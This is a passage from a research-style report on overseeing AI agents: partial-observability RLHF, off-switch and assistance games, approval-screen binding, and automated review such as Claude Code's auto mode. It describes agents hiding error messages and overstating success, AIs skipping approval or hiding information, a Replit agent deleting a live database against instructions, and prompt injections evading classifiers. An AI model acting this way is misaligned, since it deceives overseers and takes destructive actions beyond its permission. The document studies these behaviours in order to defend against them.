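At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the person overestimates π_obs more, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the person underestimates π_obs less, which is overjustification.

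The proof doesn't use the formula for the person's beliefs, so it would work for any score that differs from the true value, including one produced by automated tests. That makes the theorem very general, but also less surprising than it first sounds. It shows that a policy chosen for how good it appears must benefit from one of two kinds of error, but not how often training produces such a policy or how much harm it does. The word "deceptive" also doesn't imply a plan to mislead anyone, since it is enough for training to reward runs whose logs contain no error messages.

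### Why trust and suspicion both go wrong

In a variant of the example, a silent log has the opposite meaning. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python package, and this attempt succeeds half the time. By default, the log reports only errors, so success leaves no message. The agent can also choose a long log that records success, but the person finds it a nuisance and assigns it a penalty of 1.

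If a person is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent has a reason to skip installing NumPy, because the log will still look as if the installation worked and the agent avoids the risk of a visible failure. If the person thinks success is only 10% likely after silence, training favours the long log. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but training doesn't favour it in either case.

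A person who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the agent correctly on average. If the agent always hid its CUDA errors, that person would treat every missing message as a hidden failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. But overseers rarely know an agent's policy that well, and training keeps changing it.

Changing the log is easier. If the harness recorded every command and whether it succeeded, the overseer could tell a hidden failure from an agent that stopped, and G_obs would equal G for those runs. The agent must not be able to filter this record.

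An approval affects an AI's incentives in this way only if the developer trains on it or on similar judgements. Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' feedback. Their model also leaves out the fact that the agent writes part of what the overseer sees in an approval prompt. An agent can look successful by writing "I have made a backup", without needing to suppress an error message.

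The model applies more directly to stale displays. Suppose the overseer judges the agent's work when approving the deletion at 10:30, before the outage becomes visible. If the display doesn't show whether the agent rechecked the database, the overseer can't tell a run with a recheck from one without. Training on that judgement gives the agent no reason to recheck, and a slight reason not to if the overseer prefers faster work.

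### Modelling what the person believes

Developers who knew what a person believed could correct for it. Suppose they know that the person scores a silent log at −2, assigns a 50% chance to a hidden failure, and values stopping after the drivers at 1. The value x of a hidden failure must then satisfy 0.5 × 1 + 0.5x = −2. This gives x = −5, which is the true value, and the algorithm can stop rewarding the hidden error.

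Correct beliefs aren't always enough to identify what the person values. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the person thinks both cases are equally likely, their choices fit a value of 11 for each, but they also fit a value of 21 with errors suppressed and 1 without. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors every time.

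Lang and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown. They write the person's beliefs as a table, the matrix **B**, which turns the returns of runs into the person's estimates for logs. A second matrix, **Γ**, turns the values of individual states into the returns of runs. Even unlimited feedback can't detect a change in the returns that belongs to

**ker B ∩ im Γ**

The first part, ker **B**, contains the changes that don't affect the person's estimate for any log. The second part, im **Γ**, contains the changes that some set of values for individual states could produce. If only the zero change is in both, the feedback determines the return of every run up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. This condition holds in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example.

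The researchers tested the correction on a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly, using four settings of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback still allowed a wrong answer. In the fourth setting, with 50% success and 50% suspicion, the corrected version still produced a policy that hid errors.

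Real people's beliefs are much harder to find out. They differ from person to person, and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them, which could include whether a backup exists. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided no ambiguity remains. If some does, the correction can produce an even worse policy than ordinary training does.

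They mention two alternatives. Developers could combine judgements of partial logs, which take less effort, with some judgements of complete ones. Or people could question the model about the information it has, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Why an AI might not wait for an answer

The problems so far come from training an AI on a score that differs from what the person wants. But an AI with exactly the person's goals can still have a reason to skip approval. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies when an AI would let a human switch it off. In the game, the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI that is unsure of the human's preferences does best to wait for the human's decision.

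Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything. Their game has two players, a human and an AI, and goes as follows:

1. Chance selects a state S, and each player observes some part of it.
2. The AI acts at once, waits for the human or switches itself off.
3. If the AI waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.
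4. Both players receive the same payoff, which is u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

In one example, the AI has code that would delete files on the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy, written for version 1.0, or modern, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the payoff for running it.

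| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 refuses, because agreeing would give an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

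Suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for the human's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields +3 or −1. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies has a higher average.

The human makes no mistakes here. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0 only because she can't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer. The AI knows that legacy code can do little harm, so it does better to run the code without asking her.

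The approval request in this game gives the human only partial information, because it leaves out which kind of code the AI wants to run. If the request included this, the human would agree in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. This is higher than the average from acting without her, so the AI would always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI loses nothing by always waiting if it can tell the human everything it has observed.

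### How a better-informed human can get fewer requests

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to wait. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

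If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the AI does best to wait for her decision every time. She refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. Running type A without waiting would lower this to 5/6.

If the human sees the full version number, the AI averages 7/6 by always waiting for her decision. She refuses on version 1.0 and now agrees on 1.1, where the average of −2 and +3 is positive. The AI does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. Type A then yields a total of 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. For type B, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, which yields 6. The average is 8/6, so the AI asks the human less often when she is better informed.

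Her new information helps mainly with type B code, where it lets her avoid the crash on version 1.0 without giving up the benefit on 1.1. Her answers for those two versions are wrong for type A, so the AI does better by not consulting her on type A code. If the request stated the type of code, always waiting would yield 10/6, the best result.

Adding a little information to a request can therefore make the AI less likely to wait for the human's decision, even though including everything the AI knows would not. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it gains one more possible message to the human. They also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait. An AI that takes in far more than its overseer comes closer to this case, though the overseer usually still knows some things the AI doesn't,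 such as her own preferences.

In these games, skipping approval is good for the human because she and the AI share the same payoffs. It becomes a problem if the payoffs leave out something she cares about, such as keeping control or limiting the damage when the AI is wrong. Many current agents can't freely skip approval, because the harness holds certain calls until a human approves them. In the first game, a harness that forced the AI to ask every time would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Adding the type of code to the request would raise it to 2, which is a good argument for making requests more informative rather than reducing their number.

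### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

An AI that shares the human's goals will often reveal its failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) gives an example that contrasts with the hidden error message. An AI installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which yields +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it has an average payoff of −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the AI turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff rises to 0.5. The best AI therefore turns logging on, even though the log also reveals its failures.

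In an assistance game, a human and an AI want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what that outcome is. Emmons and colleagues ask when an AI in such a game would interfere with what the human sees. They say an action interferes if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first by removing detail or adding noise, without knowing the true state, but not the other way round.

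By this definition, an AI that deletes a line from a list is interfering if keeping the line would have changed nothing else. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons a helpful AI might still do this.

**The AI can't tell the human what it knows.** A human chooses from a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which ones work with her other software. If five are available and two work, a random choice succeeds 40% of the time. Hiding the three that don't work raises this to 100%. If the AI could send her a message, it could leave the list complete and mark the two that work. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to hide information from the human if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if it has observed nothing that she hasn't.

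**The AI can learn what the human prefers.** In one example, a human has to choose between two similar computers that use ordinary processors. The AI makes one look as if it has graphics processors and observes which one she picks. It can then use her preference when it chooses for her later. The display misleads her about the machine, even though the AI is trying to help. The AI doesn't need to do this if it and the human can tell each other what they know.

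**The human makes mistakes.** She chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Suppose she chooses by the same formula as in the RLHF model, with β = 1. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0, picks the better setting 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so she gains 3.86 on average.

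The gain in this last example is small and depends on the formula's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, a more familiar reason to prefer a summary.

Whether hiding information misleads the human depends on what she knows about the AI. If she knows that it hides only the versions that don't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Without knowing that rule, she can't tell a helpful omission from a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI never has to interfere with what the human learns to get the best results, if interference is judged in light of the AI's whole policy. But getting those results without interference may require a human who can interpret that policy, and in the example of the two computers she would have to choose against her own preference as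 a signal.

A simulation shows how an AI's knowledge and a human's mistakes affect how much the AI hides. The human chose one of five products, each with two features scored randomly between 0 and 1 and a value equal to their sum. She saw one feature of every product. The AI saw the other feature of some products and could hide up to four products from her. When the AI saw nothing she didn't, hiding products only did harm. The more the AI saw, the more products were worth hiding. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for her.

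### How far the assumptions hold

In both kinds of game, the AI shares the human's goals. An AI with different goals could have further reasons to hide information or skip approval, which these games don't cover. But the games do show that shared goals don't guarantee that an AI will show its overseer everything.

All three papers study the best possible policies. Real training has limited data and often produces worse ones, and finding the best policies can take an impractical amount of computing even with a full description of a game. A trained agent may therefore never discover the trick of hiding errors, or may hide information when it gains nothing by doing so.

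The models of people are also simple. Lang and colleagues call their model optimistic because real judgements are likely to be less consistent. But careless oversight doesn't always strengthen the incentive to hide errors. If an overseer approves everything without reading, every run earns the same feedback, so the AI gains nothing from hiding errors or from working honestly. The incentive to look good comes from overseers who read the display and respond to it.

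The off-switch games put no penalty on asking the human, but real prompts take up people's time. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work found that even the original result, in which the AI waits for a fully informed human, depends on there being no such penalty. They also leave open how often games like theirs arise in practice. A single example is enough to prove that more information can reduce waiting, but not that it commonly does.

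Experiments with trained models give some support to the results about training. Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. Lang and colleagues also cite the Wen study and see the behaviour as consistent with deceptive inflation. Coding agents' false reports fit the same pattern, since they tend to overstate success, but the reports don't show what in the agents' training caused them.

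To test whether partial views cause a model to hide failures, researchers could train several copies of it on the same tasks, with raters who see complete logs for some copies and only the final report for others. If partial views are the cause, the copies whose raters saw only the report should hide more failures.

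## Which approval screens help people decide well?

An approval screen is useful only if it describes the action that will run and presents the facts in a way that lets people judge them. Engineers can make the description accurate with techniques that work no matter who reads it. The effect on people's decisions is harder to predict and has to be tested in experiments with people.

### How binding works

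The action that runs can differ from the one the overseer approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that this was possible in four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure it. Binding prevents it. If an agent asks to delete the database "archive-2", binding works as follows:

1. The harness holds the call and records it exactly, including the tool, the target, the options and the account.
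2. It writes the record in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes.
3. Software that the agent can't influence writes the description from the record. The screen then reads "Permanently delete archive-2", whatever the agent calls the action.
4. The overseer's approval applies only to that digest. It also carries an expiry time and a number that the harness accepts only once.
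5. Just before the action runs, the harness computes the digest of the call it is about to make. If this differs from the approved digest, the harness refuses the call and the agent has to ask again.
6. In the same step, the harness marks the approval as used, so a second deletion needs a second approval.

Designers can easily overlook the third step. People can't read a digest, so the overseer reads a description of the action and approves the digest. If the agent writes the description, the digests can match even when the screen shows "archive-2" and the call deletes "archive-12". Kodathala and colleagues point out a similar gap in passkeys, a login method in which a user's phone signs a request without displaying it, so users have to trust what the page shows them.

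The description also has to distinguish between different actions. If a screen cut names after ten characters, it would show "customer-d…" for both "customer-data" and "customer-drafts", and even the most careful reader couldn't tell which one the agent would delete.

Binding an approval to a record protects only what the record contains. If the record contains only the text "python3 setup.py", someone can still change the script before it runs. The harness could add a digest of the script to the record so that any change voids the approval, but the overseer still wouldn't know what the script does.

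A UT Austin lecture illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit had access to a company's live database. Despite repeated instructions to change nothing, it ran a migration (a script that alters a database) and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The command, "npm run db:push", doesn't mention deleting anything, and no person saw the exact migration before it ran. The lecture recommends preparing the change first, then tying the approval to a digest (hash) of it. A person would then approve the migration itself, and the screen could list what it deletes.

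### Signatures and payments

Binding follows a principle older than AI agents, which designers of digital signatures call "what you see is what you sign". A signer should see exactly what the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, apply this by showing each payment on their own screen, so the user sees the real payment even if their computer has been hacked. The principle fails if whoever controls the display benefits from showing something other than what is being signed. An agent trained on people's approvals may benefit in this way, which is a good reason not to let it write the only description of an action.

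European payment rules apply the same idea to remote payments. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the code that authorises a payment must be linked to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A code for paying a bookshop €20 therefore can't be used to pay it €2,000 or to pay someone else.

Payments are an easy case because the amount and the payee cover much of what a payer needs to know. But an overseer can't tell from a database's name whether deleting it is safe, so a similar rule for agents would have to specify the facts that matter for each kind of action. Even for payments, the rule doesn't protect a customer who believes a false invoice, since they will see the correct amount and payee and approve.

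### Binding in designs for agents

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents that use a web browser. An ordinary prompt may only repeat the label of the button the agent wants to press, but a button marked "Continue" might place an order or send a payment. The paper's software reads the form behind the button and shows the user a card listing the type of action, the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't alter it, and refusal is the default. It warns the user about any outside recipient or amount that their instructions didn't mention. As the request leaves the browser, the software compares it with what the user approved and stops it if the two differ.

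The researchers tested the card on 24 tasks, 13 of which used web pages built to misuse the agent. On those pages, the harmful action went through in 78% of trials without a prompt, in 72% with an ordinary prompt and in none with the card. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without any prompt (80%).

However, a program played the user, and its rules largely determined the result. It refused every action the card marked as risky, but with the ordinary prompt it refused only if the text named an alarming action the user hadn't requested. The 0% therefore shows that the card exposed the harmful actions and the final comparison worked, but not that people would heed the warnings. In HAT-Lab, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of cases even after an alert had interrupted them.

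The choice of details the software compares at the end also matters, because any others can still change after approval. Irshad and colleagues name the recipient and the amount in one passage, and add the type of action and the destination in another.

Microsoft's design for its Agent Governance Toolkit ties each approval to a digest of the operation, according to Kodathala and colleagues. Microsoft's published sample settings for the toolkit require two approvers and set a 30-minute limit. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch about 25%. But a second approver can't supply a fact that the screen lacks. A 30-minute wait also leaves time for the facts to change. If a relevant change happens every eight hours on average, the chance of at least one during the wait is about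 6%, so the harness still has to re-validate before acting.

Binding is also the first goal of *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. Under the proposal, an approval should authorise only one exact action.

A company can adopt binding and still leave gaps. *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record for an extension to the website software TYPO3, describes a check against outdated reviews that protected one approval screen but not another. The extension could also carry out a destructive action without recording who approved it. Placing the check where the action runs, instead of in each screen, would cover every route to that action.

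Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes a tool that saves what the approver was told, with the exact action and the agent's stated reasons in separate fields. It also saves an estimate of the possible damage and instructions for undoing the action. After an accident, investigators could use this record to check whether the screen left out the decisive fact or the approver missed it.

None of these sources reports a test with human approvers. Kodathala and colleagues used simulated people and language models, and state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks.

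### Four screens for the same kind of request

Binding alone would not have saved the database at 10:30 or kept the raw invoice rows from the auditor, because each prompt named the action correctly but left out the fact that would have changed the decision.

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger for such cases and tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

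- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the same, plus the precise details of the call.
- **Chronological log:** the exact action, the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of the action.

The ledger starts with the user's restriction in the user's own words. Below that, it shows the file's history beside the pending action. Directly above the buttons, a statement combines the two, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reader still has to compare it with the restriction. The reader can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

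| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The study is useful because it separates facts that a screen lacks from facts that people miss. The log gave people more facts than the conventional prompt, and their approval rate for harmful requests was 22.5 percentage points lower. They still approved almost a third of these requests, although the log contained everything needed to recognise them as harmful, so more facts could not have prevented those mistakes.

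Comparing the ledger with the log tests whether a better arrangement of the same facts helps. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, approvals of harmful requests were 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore have prevented many mistakes or none. It probably saved some time, as decisions were about 5 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

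The ledger did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

Every participant who used the ledger saw a correct statement of the consequences. In practice, monitoring software has to infer the consequences from the agent's recorded actions. In a separate test without participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave an inconclusive result for the other six. When some of the records were missing, it flagged 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. The study didn't test whether people would notice a wrong or incomplete statement. Someone who has learned to rely on the ledger might be less likely to check it for errors.

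### Is the longer screen worth the time?

The value formula roughly estimates what these differences are worth. At its example values (1% of proposals harmful, a loss of 50 and a benefit of 1), review with the conventional prompt adds about 0.14 per proposal. The ledger raises this to about 0.24, even though people using it refused more harmless requests.

These figures would probably be lower in everyday use. Half of the study's requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to look for harm and soon saw examples. They also judged only 12 requests and had no other work to finish. Even with the conventional prompt, they refused 45% of harmful requests, while testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies differ in many other ways, but an overseer who sees one harmful request in a hundred will probably be less alert than these participants.

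The ledger also took 17 seconds longer than the conventional prompt. At the example values, the extra gain of about 0.1 justifies that time only if a routine action is worth at least three minutes of the overseer's time. Running some tests usually isn't worth that much. If the harm from a bad action were set at 500 instead of 50, the ledger would be worth using even when a routine action is worth as little as 11 seconds. A sensible harness would therefore show the full history before deletions and payments, and keep the prompt short for actions people can easily undo.

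### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested ways to review an agent's finished work in three studies of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and checked the results on Magentic-UI's ordinary screen. One of nine pizza orders went wrong, as did five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

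In the failed pizza order, the overseer believed the log's count of three items when the cart held two. A count taken directly from the cart would have corrected the error, whereas a clearer layout of the log would have repeated it.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the differences may be due to some tasks being easier. The participants' explanations are more informative, because they show that many accepted a wrong answer when the agent's approach looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed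 from the plan seem logical". The flowchart may have done worst because it emphasises the approach.

The third study compared the ordinary screen with a new one that combined a specification with the agent's full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers on each screen, two of which were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
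| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen seems to have helped people find errors faster, although the interval for this effect is also consistent with no difference. It didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. Judging by the published averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, because people rejected two of them on the ordinary screen and none on the new one.

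People who missed an error were more confident with the new screen, though there were only 11 such judgements per screen and the interval barely excludes no effect. The screen's green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, so if the trace was wrong, the tick was too. If the ticks did contribute, a tidy presentation of the agent's claims would be riskier than an untidy one, because it makes false claims more convincing.

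The ledger's facts came from a recorder instead of the agent, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than the log users' did. The two studies differ too much to show that the source of the facts caused the difference. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden an advantage of one screen over the other.

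### Showing age, source and gaps

A prompt for the database could combine these ideas in a few lines. This is how an invented one might look at 10:30, if the harness checks the database again when the overseer opens the request:

| Information | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete archive-2 | Recorded call | Fixed by binding |
| Writes in the last 30 days: none | Database | 20 seconds |
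| Connected services: one, since 10:10 | Database | 20 seconds |
| Only backup of another system: unknown | Not checked | – |
| "This database is unused" | Agent | 90 minutes |

The overseer can now see that the agent's claim is old and conflicts with a newer reading. If the screen didn't show each statement's source and age, "unused" and "one connected service" would look equally reliable, and the overseer would have to guess which to believe.

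There is little direct evidence that people would use this information well. The experiment with radar images tested how well people read ages, but not how they used them. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, but they didn't test whether people give such text less weight or read it like the rest of the prompt.

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted to know when the agent had looked for something without finding it, and one preferred the specification because it was the only summary that showed this. The third study's screen marked a requirement with a yellow question mark if its status was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers tested these marks only together with the rest of the screen, so their separate effect is unknown. The ledger is also designed to show when evidence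 is missing.

An "unknown" label is useful only if the overseer can do something about it. The row about backups could offer a button that runs the missing check, or the harness could refuse to delete anything until that check has run. A screen can't list everything that nobody checked, so it should include a gap only if the missing fact could change the decision. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study already found the amount of material overwhelming, and listing unimportant unknowns would make the important ones harder to spot.

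### Asking less often

Approval systems can also help overseers by giving them fewer requests to judge. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. The agent first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. A statistical model then scores the proposed action using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, and the agent's self-reported confidence. In the paper's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran without a prompt. Those scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but appeared in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards. The agent asked for approval only when the score was below 0.20.

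The design reflects what developers say they want. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred to be consulted at important milestones, and two preferred to be consulted only when something risky or unexpected came up. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end. These preferences don't show when people catch the most errors.

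Nobody has tested Hedwig in a formal user study. Shukla and colleagues trained it on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, then had it make 11 changes to a small program for each. It asked six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. A language model judged four requests necessary for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one. Hedwig made all four necessary requests, whereas Claude Code, working from written instructions, made two. Each setup was run only once, so the test mainly shows that the mechanism can adapt.

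Asking people to approve fewer actions can prevent more harm only if they judge the remaining requests better. Suppose a filter lets a fifth of harmful actions through without asking anyone. If people used to catch 13.6% of all harmful actions, they would have to catch 17% of the rest to prevent as much harm as before. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% early in their sessions, so this seems achievable if fatigue caused their later decline. Even if the filter prevented no more harm than before, it would save time and people would refuse fewer harmless actions.

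Learning from past approvals is risky, though. Most of the testers approved a dangerous command, and a system that treats such approvals as evidence of trust would ask even less often about similar commands. Hedwig partly guards against this by also recording how carefully developers review changes and whether tests pass. But in the demonstration, training gave the agent's stated confidence more weight as a reason to act without a prompt, so an agent that is confident but wrong could avoid review.

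Hedwig also doesn't account for whether an action can be undone. After a developer has approved the deletion of twenty test databases, it might stop asking for approval and delete one that has no backup. A rule that every database deletion needs approval would prevent this, because Hedwig applies its fixed rules before it checks the developer's history.

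## Would automated reviewers do better?

A harness can send each consequential action to a second AI model instead of a person. This avoids delays when a person is in a meeting and lapses in attention after fifty prompts. The model also answers within seconds, so the live state has little time to change. However, it can judge only from the information it receives, which may be as incomplete or outdated as a person's display.

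### How Claude Code's auto mode works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode runs most read-only actions without review, as Manual mode does. It does the same for actions that the user's rules allow, unless a rule is broad enough to let the agent run any program. The agent can also edit files in the project folder without review, because programmers can inspect and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. A model called the classifier reviews most of the remaining actions.

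The classifier first gives a quick verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it reconsiders the same material, this time reasoning before it decides. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick verdict alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

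| Information | Does the classifier see it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and the project's standing instructions | Yes |
| The agent's commands | Yes, apart from simple lookups |
| The agent's descriptions and reasons | No |
| The results of earlier commands | No |
| Whether the project has changes not yet saved in version control | Yes, before commands that could discard them |

Anthropic withholds the agent's own words from the classifier so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. The classifier can often make the right decision from the user's request and the agent's command alone. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. But if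 the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can also approve a blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

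### What the 89% catch rate shows

In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

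At the earlier stakes (1% of proposals harmful, a loss of 50 from each harmful action and a benefit of 1 from each harmless one), a reviewer that catches 89% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless ones adds about 0.44 per proposal, compared with about 0.04 for the testers. The comparison is rough because the classifier's two rates come from different tests.

The 52 real cases were harder to judge than the testers' clearly dangerous commands. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also changed the reviewing model since then. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed.

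In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to judge how much the user authorised, based on a few casual sentences.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions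 with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These results favour auto mode but don't show that it caused the difference. The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people working on risky systems may have been more likely to choose manual approval, which could make auto mode look safer. A model did the grading, and Anthropic, which develops auto mode, ran the analysis.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each kind. A trial that randomly assigned willing users to a mode and counted harm in every session would avoid both problems.

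### A reviewer with a partial view

The classifier improved when it received more context. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding information such as whether a code repository is public and what state the project is in. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

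The same command can be routine or harmful depending on context. Sending code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. A classifier without information about which kind of repository it is has the same limit as a person with a partial display. Facts alone may not explain the improvement, because Anthropic also added rules about handling sensitive data.

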